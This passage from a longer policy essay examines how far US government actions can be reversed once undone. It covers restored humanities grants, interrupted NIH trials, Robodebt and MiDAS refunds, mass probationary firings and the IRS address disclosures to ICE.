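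NEH has to restore the grants one at a time. According to its *Reinstatements of Terminated Awards Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published on June 17, each recipient must submit a form about its staff, its budget and its ability to finish the project. NEH handles the forms in the order they arrive and has warned that its limited staff may need several months. A grant restarts only when NEH issues a revised notice. In a discussion among university grant administrators that began with Andersen (2026), *NEH Reinstatements*, an administrator at Central Washington University said the form was very short and contained no new conditions, but a lawyer had advised her to watch for new terms in the revised award.

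NEH gives reinstated grants three months for restarting and a further extension that depends on how long the grant still had to run. A grant with four months left in April 2025 that NEH reinstates on June 30, 2026, now runs until January 31, 2027, which is 18 months after its original end date. Recipients can also claim the cost of work they did while the grant was terminated, if the grant would have covered it. In its example for longer grants, NEH miscalculates the end date, adding 19 months to August 31, 2026, and getting November 30, 2027, instead of March 31, 2028.

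NEH's *Restarting Your Project* (2026) limits reinstatement to the unspent balance of the original grant. A college that let its research assistant go must recruit and train a replacement out of that balance, at 2026 wages. NEH can also refuse to reinstate a grant if the organization cannot find qualified people to do the work, even if it lost its original staff because of the termination.

Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reported the offers at the end of June. Recipients had until November 30, 2026, to submit the form without requesting an extension. NEH may now close the grants of those who did not respond, using April 4, 2025, as the end date. A federal appeals court is still considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page by the advocacy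 group Constitutional Accountability Center. If the government won on that point alone, McMahon's two other grounds would still support her order.

### Why a canceled termination does not bring payment

McMahon avoided ordering payment because the Tucker Act gives the Court of Federal Claims exclusive power over contract claims against the government for more than $10,000. Ordinary federal courts therefore cannot order the government to pay what it owes under such contracts. They can cancel an unlawful policy, which the Court of Federal Claims has no general power to do. The government argued that the whole NEH case was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and asked her only to set the terminations aside.

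A grant recipient may therefore need two lawsuits, and often cannot pursue them at the same time because another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit based on substantially the same facts is pending in another court. The Supreme Court acknowledged in 2011 that plaintiffs may have to choose between partial remedies in different courts.

Researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, soon met this problem. A June ruling ordered NIH to restore some canceled grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). In August the Supreme Court let NIH go ahead with terminations while the case continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose opinion was decisive, wrote that the law forces plaintiffs to choose between the two courts. A year later another appeals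 court also split the remedy, blocking the mass freeze on climate and infrastructure grants but holding that judges could not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

The two-court system sends disputes over government contracts to specialist judges and spares the Treasury from paying money on a preliminary order and then having to recover it. A large university with a clear contract can probably afford to wait, but an individual's legal costs can consume much of the claim. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, lost a $60,000 grant before it began. If she hired a lawyer at $400 an hour to recover it, 75 hours of work would cost half the grant. The Court of Federal Claims can add interest only where a contract or an act of Congress expressly provides for it. The court might also decline the case. In 2017, one of its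 judges held that an agreement to fund a Louisiana parish's flood recovery was not a contract the court could enforce, because the government received nothing in return.

The government could settle such a debt with one payment instruction, but recipients may have to sue twice to get it, so the loss may be reversible only at a cost.

### Projects that missed their moment

Some humanities projects can wait a year without much harm. A historian who has kept her notes can go back to her book, and a library can scan newspapers in 2027 that it meant to scan in 2025. Projects that depend on a particular date or group of people are harder to revive.

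LAist's *California colleges lost millions in humanities purge. Their projects might not recover* (2025) reports that the University of Southern California lost a grant for 18 public conversations about the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. The anniversary fell on July 4, 2026, less than three weeks after NEH published its reinstatement terms. The article also reports that California State University, Bakersfield, had to cancel a $183,000 workshop on immigration and farming after it had accepted teachers. The university can run a workshop later, but not in time for the teachers who needed it that summer.

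At Cal State San Bernardino, Michelle Lorimer had spent months on a nearly $150,000 project to teach national history through local events. Student teachers were due to begin that fall. After the government terminated the grant, a colleague planned to help her shrink the project to fit smaller private donations. Lorimer told a reporter that applying for federal money again would be a waste of time. Reinstating the grant cannot restore the year of training those students lost, and Lorimer may not apply again.

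Scholars had arranged their work around the grants. Kadetsky's grant required a year's leave from her job, and Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers, said hers did too. Nicole Jenkins of Howard University passed up other fellowships. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from NEH. McMahon counted both the interruption of research and publication and the damage to free expression as irreparable injury. She was right about the interruption for some projects but probably too broad about others, since many books were merely late.

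After NEH reversed its decision to end support for California Humanities, the state's humanities council, the council's president told KQED that he estimated only about half of its funding was available again. The council had suspended more than 110 of its own grants, so the cut also affected filmmakers, theaters and museums that had no direct dealings with NEH.

McMahon's ruling also did not restore NEH's own capacity. The administration had set out to cut two-thirds of the agency's staff. In 2025, McMahon dismissed the challenges to the staff cuts and program closures, partly because the plaintiffs lacked the right to sue over them. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has appealed that dismissal and announced a hearing for May 29 (ACLS 2026). A much smaller agency now has to process more than 1,400 possible reinstatements, and one NEH employee told Ables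 and Kingsberry they doubted it had the staff to administer them.

### Interrupted clinical trials

Medical trials are hard to pause because they depend on treating and measuring people on schedule. In November 2025, Vishal Patel and two colleagues published a count of the trials that lost NIH funding that year. They identified 11,008 trials with NIH funding between February 28 and August 15, of which 383, or 3.5%, lost grants, according to Fierce Healthcare's *NIH grant cuts have disrupted hundreds of clinical trials, study finds*. Of those 383, 118 were cancer trials. Infectious disease had the highest share of trials affected, at more than 14%, according to Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025).

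The total of more than 74,000 patients covers only 43 of the 383 trials, according to MedPath's *NIH grant terminations disrupt 383 clinical trials affecting over 74000 participants* (2025). Those 43 trials had finished recruiting but were still under way. Stopping a trial at that stage is especially wasteful because researchers have already spent the money to find participants and may not yet have results.

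Patel warned that an interrupted trial often cannot resume where it stopped. If a trial compares patients' blood pressure after six months and the clinic is closed that month, nobody can take the measurement later. Participants also drop out, and losing a third of them makes the trial's margin of error about 22% wider, because the margin depends on the square root of the number of participants. If sicker patients are more likely to leave, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, and more money or new participants do not fix that. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* also concludes that interruption can damage a trial irreparably even where legal action has reversed the cut.

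The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, replied that the grants generally pay for research and that the institutions remain responsible for patients' care. This reasonably answers the fear that patients would lose standard treatment, but it does not help people who took the risks of an experimental drug for a study that may now produce no result. Anupam Jena, one of Patel's coauthors, called this a broken commitment to them.

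How far a funding cut can be undone depends heavily on the stage at which the money stops. Science News' *Clinical trials face uncertain futures amid Trump cuts* describes trials of COVID-19 vaccines in transplant patients that lost the money for their final analyses. The data already existed, so a later grant could in principle still pay for those analyses. In March 2025, NIH also ended funding for a research network on HIV in adolescents. It later restored the money, but by then the network had halted studies and laid off staff. The network also had to drop research on transgender youth, a group at higher risk of HIV, to match the government's new priorities.

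Even finding out which grants have resumed is difficult. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* examines grants for doctoral students, using a database that volunteers compile from government records, court filings and researchers' reports. The volunteers list some grants as "possibly reinstated", usually because a court has ordered reinstatement but nobody has confirmed that payments have resumed.

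### Refunds after automated debt collection

Grant terminations mostly affected institutions and professionals. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands made comparable mistakes when they accused people on low or interrupted incomes of owing money. All three eventually paid back large sums.

| System | Who was affected | Error | Time to repayment | Paid or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 people | No legal basis for any debt based only on averaged income | Up to 5 years (2015 to 2020) | A$751 million in refunds, A$587 million in compensation |
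| MiDAS, Michigan | 62,784 fraud findings reviewed | 85% of fully automated findings wrong, 44% of those with staff involvement | Up to 4 years (2013 to 2017) | About $21 million in refunds, $20 million settlement |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims | No single rate | More than 10 years in the earliest cases | More than €5 billion |

Under **Robodebt**, which began in 2015, Australia's welfare agency compared people's benefit records with their annual income from the tax office. Where the two disagreed, the software could divide the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treat the result as the person's actual earnings in each. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits only in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The agency then demanded that people repay benefits unless they could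 prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

The government stopped the practice in November 2019, when it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. It announced refunds in May 2020. In his 2021 judgment approving a class settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,970 each. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission then exposed how long officials had known of the legal problems, and the claimants reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs.

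Refunds were comparatively simple because the agency could identify debts based on averaging and had records of what people had paid. Compensation took five years longer. Neither could make up for some losses. The royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident that there had been other such tragedies.

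**MiDAS.** Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System in October 2013 and, until 2015, let it make fraud findings without staff review. It too could spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who truthfully reported weeks without pay appeared to be lying. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a lack of reply as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount and 12% interest. A person accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

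After a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed its fraud findings. In an early group of 22,427 automated cases, 93% were wrong. The full review, completed in 2017, found errors in 85% of 40,195 automated findings and in 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part, which is still far too high a rate for accusations of fraud.

The state refunded about $21 million using the agency's own records, but claimants had also described bankruptcies and lost homes. Michigan argued that they could not sue it for such damages, and compensating them required a change in the law. In 2022, the state's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could sue, because the agency had taken their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after the system began.

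Software had a smaller role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a model that scored benefit applications by risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants held Dutch nationality, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. Much of the harm came from a rule that officials applied until 2019, under which a parent who had not paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit. A mother who had received €15,000 and paid €300 too little could have to repay all €15,000. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the treatment of these parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

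No error rate fits this case, because the software picked people for checks and the rule itself was disproportionate. The government offered recognized victims at least €30,000 each, canceled their debts to public bodies and took over many of their private debts. This came closer to restoration in the wide sense than anything Australia or Michigan attempted, but it was also far slower and more expensive. Caseworkers had to reconstruct up to fifteen years of families' finances, and the initial budget of about €500 million grew more than tenfold.

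The loss of children is the hardest harm to assess. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, counted 1,675 children of affected parents whom the authorities placed outside the home between 2015 and 2021. It later compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the benefits affair had made such measures more likely. Many placements may have had other causes, but the comparison does not show what happened in any one family. If debt contributed to a placement, canceling the debt does not return the years that the parents and child spent apart, and a child who was six at the time may now be an adult.

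## Firings and reinstatement

An agency can repay a dismissed employee's lost salary years later, but returning them to their place in the organization gets harder each month.

### Why courts treat lost pay as repairable

US judges deciding whether a dismissal does irreparable harm usually consider only the lost salary. The leading case is *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, dismissed Jeanne Murray after about four months, while she was still on probation and could be dismissed with few formalities. She argued that the agency had relied on her conduct in an earlier job, which would have entitled her to advance notice and a chance to respond. A judge ordered the agency to keep her on while she appealed.

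The Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three. It held that a temporary loss of income is not usually irreparable harm if the employee can recover the money later. Having few savings or trouble finding work does not change this, because most dismissed people face the same problems. The Court also gave little weight to the damage to her reputation, though it accepted that harm could be irreparable in a "genuinely extraordinary situation".

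The Court relied partly on the Back Pay Act, under which a wrongly dismissed federal employee can recover lost wages, less anything earned elsewhere. If ordinary hardship were enough for an injunction, agencies would have to keep almost everyone who appealed. That reasoning works for one employee with a good claim to back pay, but less well when agencies dismiss thousands of people at once, because the public also loses the work they would have done.

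### How 25,000 probationers lost their jobs

On January 20, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, told other agencies to list their probationary employees. Most were in their first or second year, but some had worked for the government for decades and were on probation again after a promotion or transfer. On February 14, OPM told agencies to dismiss, by the end of February 17, every probationary employee they had not identified as "mission-critical." In his *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put the total at 25,406 dismissals in less than a month.

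Agencies that wanted to keep probationary employees had to ask OPM. The head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, decided to keep all 20 of the board's. She then had to write to OPM again, explaining that 13 of them were working on an airliner collision near Washington and four on a crash in Philadelphia. An OPM adviser replied that it was "fine to exempt them".

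OPM also supplied a form letter telling each person that the dismissal was "based on your performance". Alsup found no mention in the record of any dismissed probationer's poor performance. Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026), written for workers at the Departments of Homeland Security and the Interior, describes how the departments chose whom to dismiss. Homeland Security officials read position descriptions and asked whether the agency needed the function. The Interior Department considered 4,101 positions and eliminated 1,712.

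People seem to have chosen whom to fire, since Alsup's order describes emailed lists, a daily tracker of dismissals and the form letter, but no program that picked names. The firings still resembled a batch action because agencies applied one rule to thousands of people and gave them all the same false reason. One ruling could therefore cover everyone, as with the humanities grants.

### Reinstated, but often on paid leave

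About a month after the firings, two judges ordered agencies to reverse them. On March 13, Judge William Alsup told six departments to reinstate more than 16,000 people immediately, in a suit by nonprofits and other groups over the loss of government services. The same evening, Judge James Bredar of Baltimore ordered 18 agencies to reinstate probationary employees temporarily, in a suit by 19 states and the District of Columbia.

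By March 17, the 18 agencies had canceled most of the dismissals. The counts in CBS News' *Court records show how many federal workers were fired and rehired* add up to 24,583 people fired. Some of the agencies' reports follow, with details from Michigan Public's *Firing federal employees was swift. Unwinding the terminations is proving complicated* and News From The States.

| Agency | Fired | Position on March 17, 2025 |
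|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 7,613 | The tax agency had emailed 6,387 of its 7,315 fired workers |
| Agriculture | 5,714 | All reinstated, with a gradual return to duty planned; 1,070 seasonal workers back on unpaid status |
| Commerce | 791 | 27 reinstated earlier, 764 on paid leave; full duty planned within a week |
| Transportation | 775 | Return to duty due on March 20 |
| Energy | 555 | Paid leave until staff restored badges and computer access |
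| Education | 65 | All on paid leave |

Most of the 18 agencies put the returning workers on paid leave, and many did not say when or whether they would work again. Bredar's order allowed paid leave, but Alsup's did not, because it "would not restore the services the preliminary injunction intends to restore". A payroll office can reinstate a fisheries biologist on paper with one entry, but she can't resume her job until she can log in and someone assigns her work. Personnel officials complained that they had to issue new badges and equipment and re-enroll people in benefits. They also warned of confusion if an appeals court reversed the orders.

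Small agencies could reinstate staff faster. The National Science Foundation dismissed its probationary employees on February 18 and rehired nearly all of them on March 3, according to a March 2025 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### The Supreme Court's stay

On April 8, the Supreme Court suspended Alsup's reinstatement order because the nonprofits had not shown that they had *standing*, the right to bring the case. The next day, an appeals court suspended Bredar's order, finding that he probably lacked jurisdiction. Neither court decided whether the firings were lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers*.

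Fired employees can sue, but under *Sampson v. Murray* courts usually treat their lost pay as repairable. The nonprofits and states alleged losses that back pay would not repair, such as missing services, but courts held that they could not bring the claim. A judge who considers each plaintiff separately may therefore find none with both standing and irreparable harm, even if the combined damage is large.

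Government Executive's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes* (2025) reported that only some agencies fired people again after the stay, among them the Departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Housing and Urban Development. Federal Pension Advisors' *How Many Federal Employees Have Been Fired?* cites reported OPM data showing that about 6,900 probationers remained fired after the reinstatements. That would be 27% of Alsup's total, but the 6,900 figure comes secondhand from a financial adviser's website and may be based on a different starting count.

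The other 73% also cannot be counted as people who got their old jobs back. Some accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. The health department told a court that it had already sent new layoff notices to more than 300 of the 2,400 probationers it had reinstated. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) notes that OPM's data do not show how many people agencies rehired after a separation.

### Why Alsup did not order reinstatement again

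On September 12, 2025, Alsup ruled that OPM had no authority to direct the firings and that they were unlawful. He wrote that he would ordinarily reinstate the probationary employees, but he declined because he expected the Supreme Court to overrule him and because "too much water has now passed under the bridge".

The reversal Alsup expected was a legal obstacle to enforcing a reinstatement order, and it had no bearing on whether an agency could take its workers back. Reversal wasn't certain, because the Supreme Court's April stay was based on the nonprofits' standing and Alsup had since found that he could hear the unions' claims. But he had good reason to expect it, since in July 2025 the Court had also suspended one order blocking layoffs across 22 agencies and another requiring the Department of Education to reinstate nearly 1,400 people.

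The passage of time made reinstatement harder. Alsup wrote that the workers had found new jobs, that many would be unwilling or unable to return, and that reorganizations had left many with no post to return to. The courts caused much of the delay. Of the 210 days between February 14 and his ruling, 157 came after the Supreme Court's stay. In March, when a month had passed, the agencies canceled most of the firings within days.

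The Education Department case shows how a stay can make a later remedy pointless. Howe reports in *The status of Trump's RIFs* that the department carried out its layoffs once the Supreme Court suspended the order against them. Some of the challengers then told the appeals court that the order could no longer preserve the situation it was meant to protect. By the summer of 2026, time had also become an obstacle in another case, where an appeals judge questioned what would happen if a court undid the government's mass resignation offer more than a year after workers had accepted it, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit*.

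Alsup's practical reasons do not fully justify refusing reinstatement to everyone. He could have ordered agencies to offer people their posts back where the posts still existed, and anyone who had moved on could have declined. When agencies reinstated people in March, two of the 366 fired by the General Services Administration and one of the 313 fired by Homeland Security declined. More would probably have declined in September, but that would have made the order easier to carry out. By the International Law Commission's strict standard of impossibility, firings from posts that still existed could be undone, though with difficulty. Alsup's expectation that a higher court would reverse him better explains why nobody got a job back.

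### Whether the workers had moved on

Jessie Beck, a biologist who had worked with Alaskan fisheries to protect seabirds, lost her job ten months after starting it. She told NPR that Judge Alsup was wrong and that she and many others would return immediately (Connecticut Public, *A judge ruled their firings were illegal*, 2025). She had since pieced together short-term work. A health technology specialist, chosen from 1,300 applicants for three positions, had not found a job.

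Fired workers later ran a survey to answer Alsup's remark, and 27 UNIHTED's *The Probationary Project* presents the results. The survey drew 306 responses from 43 states and the Virgin Islands. About 17% of respondents were still unemployed a year after the firings, according to Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026). The largest group had sent more than 100 applications. People who were still angry or unemployed were probably more likely to answer, and the organizers say it is not a research project.

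Even so, the survey partly supports Alsup. If 17% of such a group were unemployed after a year, most of the others had probably found some work or returned to government, as 25% of respondents had. But someone who takes a worse job to pay the rent may still want the old one back. One respondent wrote that the firing had set back their career by more than ten years. Alsup gave no figures on how many would have accepted an offer of reinstatement, and the survey doesn't show this either.

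### The false reason

Alsup ordered agencies, by November 14, 2025, to amend personnel files and send each fired worker a letter stating, "You were not terminated on the basis of your personal performance." In earlier letters, agencies had said that they disagreed with the court and were writing only because it had ordered them to. Alsup banned such statements. He also barred agencies from backdating a second firing to the date of the first, which protected the pay and service that workers had gained in between.

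Unlike most remedies for dismissal, correcting an employee's file can be done at little cost, even years later. Its effect depends on whether a future employer reads the corrected file. Alsup had written in April that a false performance finding would "persist for the working life of each civil servant". *Sampson v. Murray* involved one employee's claim of damage to her reputation, whereas here the government had put the same false statement in thousands of files, which looks much closer to an extraordinary situation.

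The government appealed. In August 2026 it argued that OPM had acted within its powers and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

Employees who took their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals, have had mixed results. Judges dismissed some appeals as moot because the employees were already back at work with their losses repaid, according to Federal Worker Rights' *Responding to OPM director Scott Kupor on probationary employee terminations* (2025). An administrative judge held that the board had no power to hear the case of the workers from Homeland Security and the Interior. The board can hear probationers' appeals against a *reduction in force*, the government's term for a layoff. The judge accepted that the agencies had chosen people by position to shrink the workforce, but did not count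 this as a formal reduction in force. The workers' lawyers were still contesting her decision in July 2026, 17 months after the firings. OPM has proposed a rule under which it would decide probationers' appeals itself, and it told GAO that probationers have no right of appeal until it finishes the rule.

### What back pay leaves out

Suppose an employee earns $78,000 a year and wins her job back after seven months. She lost $45,500 in wages and earned $15,000 in temporary work, so she receives $30,500 plus interest. This brings her total income close to what it would have been, but she still owes the penalty on the loan she took out, and the illness she ignored while she had no health insurance is still untreated. In a report by Government Executive (2026), one fired worker described colleagues who had borrowed money and started new medication.

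The public gets even less from back pay. If an agency pays 1,000 such employees to stay at home for six months, it spends $39 million and loses 500 years of work. Back pay for the same period costs the same before deductions and recovers none of the work. Beck's seabird project depended on fishing crews and a season. The health specialist had planned to use AI to find errors in clinical data, and he did not know whether anyone else would take up that work.

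Survey respondents described heavier workloads for remaining staff and a loss of institutional knowledge. Many had worked for years as contractors doing the same job before the government hired them. A team can relearn some of the lost knowledge, but a returning employee may find that the colleague who knew the rest has left. An agency that reinstates 60 of 100 people may recover much less than 60% of what the team could do if the missing 40 include the only person licensed to run a laboratory.

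### Layoff notices withdrawn within a day

On October 10, 2025, during a government shutdown, the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to about 1,760 people. It had meant to send 982. In a court filing, the department blamed the other 778 notices, or 44%, on "data discrepancies and processing errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Department Accidentally Laid Off Nearly 800 Workers* (2025). Many of the notices went to staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC staff union counted more than 1,300 notices there, and the agency withdrew about 700 of them a day later, according to Government Executive's *CDC employees sort through chaotic ‘outbreak of firings’ followed by some reversals* (2025). The department's filing gave no separate figure for the CDC.

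These mistakes were easy to undo because they had not yet taken effect. The law generally requires notice before a layoff, so the recipients still had their jobs and salaries. In The Fiscal Times' *White House Reinstates Hundreds of Employees Fired From CDC* (2025), a department spokesman said that those with incorrect notices "were never separated from the agency". The department also knew whom it had meant to dismiss, so it could find the errors by comparing two lists. The February firings had no list of correct dismissals to check against, because the rule itself was at fault.

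The remaining notices took longer to undo. A court blocked the layoffs, and the department withdrew the last 954 notices about seven weeks after sending them. It told recipients to return on their next scheduled workday, according to BenefitsPRO's *HHS rescinds layoffs for employees following federal court injunction* (2025). The government dropped its appeal in January 2026 and reached a settlement in principle with the unions that September.

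A layoff notice can still affect employees after an agency withdraws it. One CDC employee whose layoff the agency reversed felt numb, and another with more than 20 years at the agency was unsure about returning if it canceled the notice. A third was on leave and needed the ethics office's permission to take other work, but the layoffs had apparently reduced that office too. Aryn Melton Backus, a health communication specialist, had received three termination notices in a year. After the agency withdrew the latest, she was still on the administrative leave that had kept her from working for months, according to FedScoop's *CDC sent RIF notices, then pulled some back*.

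### What is known about layoff software

There is evidence that software helps prepare federal layoffs, but not that it chose the people in any layoff discussed here. In a formal layoff, the agency ranks employees in similar jobs on a retention register by type of appointment, veteran's status, length of service and performance, then releases people from the bottom. AutoRIF, a Pentagon program written decades ago, automates this work. In 2025, developers at OPM, directed by DOGE, built a faster web version and renamed it the Workforce Reshaping Tool, according to a Reuters report carried in Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government to Use Software for Rapid Layoffs* (2025). OPM offers the tool to other agencies for generating registers, according to its *Reductions in Force* page.

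A data error in a register can be hard to repair, because moving one person changes other people's positions. Suppose an agency must release two of five analysts. Rosa should rank second, but her file shows 4 years of service instead of 14, so she drops to fourth and loses her job. David, who should have ranked fourth, moves up to third and stays. Restoring Rosa means dismissing David or paying for an extra analyst. Some released employees can also take the jobs of lower-ranked colleagues (a practice called "bump and retreat"), so one error can affect several offices. If the agency finds the error before sending notices, it only has to correct the file and rerun the program.

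It is not known which layoffs used AutoRIF. Abigail Kunkler, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote in March 2025 that it was also unclear how DOGE was changing the tool or whether the changes involved AI (Kunkler (2025), in *Seems a bit DOGE-y*). An official at the health department attributed the October mistakes to a "coding error", but press accounts of its court filing do not name a program. The fault could have been in the ranking, the personnel records or the mailing list. Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, pointed to a shortage of personnel staff, who had been affected by the same cuts. The Food and Drug Administration also mailed some workers layoff packets containing their colleagues' Social Security numbers, a disclosure that could not be withdrawn.

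### When the law closes or delays a removal

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold President Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty. The Court held that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported it. A lower court had ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

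Returning Slaughter to office would have been simple in practice, since the job still existed and she wanted it, but she cannot be reinstated because her removal was lawful. The probationary employees in Judge Alsup's case have a ruling that their firings were unlawful but no order returning them to work. A count of reinstatements would not distinguish the two outcomes.

In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's governing board while her lawsuit continues. Trump had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before her appointment. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the Court found the government unlikely to succeed because it had not given her a chance to answer the accusation. Trump may still be able to remove her by following the proper procedure. Justice Barrett,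 who dissented, thought that blocking a president from removing an official was itself irreparable harm. Justice Jackson thought the government's argument about harm was not close to succeeding.

Cook kept her office throughout, so if she wins a final ruling, the court will have nothing to restore. Had she left in 2025, a successor might have taken her seat and voted on interest rates, and no court could undo those votes. Pausing one removal is also much easier than pausing 25,000, because a judge can hear the accusation and her response in a single case.

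The two rulings did not settle how much power a president has to dismiss ordinary civil servants. The Court did not address officials appointed by agency heads, and its reasoning may affect the job protections of career staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman of New York rejected the government's argument that the civil service law intrudes on the president's Article II power and held that firings on that basis were unlawful, as Wagner reported in *Judge* (2026). If higher courts disagree, some wrongly dismissed career employees could lose their legal claim to reinstatement even while their posts are still vacant.

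## Disclosed records

If an agency pays the wrong person, a refund puts both sides back where they were. Returning a record sent to the wrong office does little to undo the disclosure, because the agency never lost the record and the office would still know what it learned.

How far a disclosure can be undone depends on what the receiver has done with the record. It may have saved copies on a laptop or in a nightly backup, or acted on the record, for example by sending officers to an address. Merging the record into its own files is the hardest step to reverse. Once an office has typed a new address over an old one, the entry looks like any other. To remove it, the office needs a note of where it came from and a copy of what it replaced.

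### How the IRS matched addresses for ICE

In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, gave the last known addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. ICE had asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million.

Tax records are confidential unless a statute allows their release. Congress made this the rule in section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after Watergate and White House efforts to harass people on an "enemies list". One exception lets another agency obtain some information without a court order for a non-tax criminal investigation. The agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the law it is enforcing and a specific reason. Only officials "personally and directly engaged in" the investigation may receive the information. Deportation does not qualify because it is a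 civil matter, but willfully staying more than 90 days after a final removal order is a crime, and ICE relied mainly on that crime to invoke the exception.

For years the IRS refused requests that sought only an address. It signed an agreement with ICE on April 7, 2025, and removed the rule against such requests from its manual ten days later. Judge Talwani described ICE's requests in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026), a Massachusetts lawsuit.

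| ICE's request | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 18, 2025 | About 700,000 | Refused |
| June 5, 2025 | 7,615,279, the "full alien population" | Rejected two days later |
| June 24, 2025 | About 7.3 million | Rejected as deficient |
| June 27, 2025 | About 1.28 million | 47,289 addresses disclosed on August 7 |

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), Treasury officials told IRS staff to bypass the official whose team had rejected the previous request on legal grounds and to ask a different one, who approved the new request the same day. ICE named a single employee as personally engaged in all 1.28 million investigations.

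The IRS then wrote a program to compare ICE's list with its own records. If ICE had supplied a Social Security number or another taxpayer number, the program looked for the same number and name. It checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code, and did not compare the addresses themselves. If ICE had supplied no taxpayer number, the name and address had to match exactly.

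The IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the program in *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026). Entries that passed included "failed to provide" followed by a nonexistent ZIP code, and an address with no ZIP code but a five-digit house number. The program also missed people it was meant to find, because it treated "AVE" and "AVE." as different streets.

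### Two counts of the same fault

On February 11, 2026, the IRS admitted in court that some of the addresses ICE had supplied were incomplete, and estimated that these made up less than 5% of the 47,289 matches, or fewer than 2,365. Two weeks later Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was hearing the Center for Taxpayer Rights case in Washington, put the number of violations at "approximately 42,695" (Hussein, 2026, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times’*).

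The IRS had counted only the entries that were visibly useless as addresses, but Kollar-Kotelly counted every disclosure that the program made by matching a number and a name, about 90% of the total. The IRS made these disclosures without checking that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address, as section 6103 requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) traces the figure to the IRS's declaration.

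For most of the 42,695, the IRS probably found the right person and sent the intended address, since both number and name matched. That makes the disclosure harder to undo than the release of a false record, because an agency that discloses a true record it should have kept confidential has no error to correct.

IRS staff did not review the matches by hand until TIGTA raised concerns in November and December 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, learned of the problem on January 23, 2026, 169 days after the transfer. An agency that noticed a mistaken payment that late would have missed the banks' five-day window for reversing it, but could still have billed the recipient.

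### What deletion can prove

The obvious remedy is to delete the copies. Section 6103 already requires an agency that has finished using tax records to return them, with all copies, or make them "undisclosable". The agency is usually the one that knows when it has finished. In November 2025 Kollar-Kotelly ordered the Treasury secretary to require ICE to comply. She could not order ICE directly because the plaintiffs had not sued it.

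In January the Treasury asked DHS for "appropriate disposal" of only the records based on incomplete addresses, according to FedScoop's *IRS official says agency improperly shared some taxpayer data with ICE*. Full compliance would still have left ICE with at least 95% of the file.

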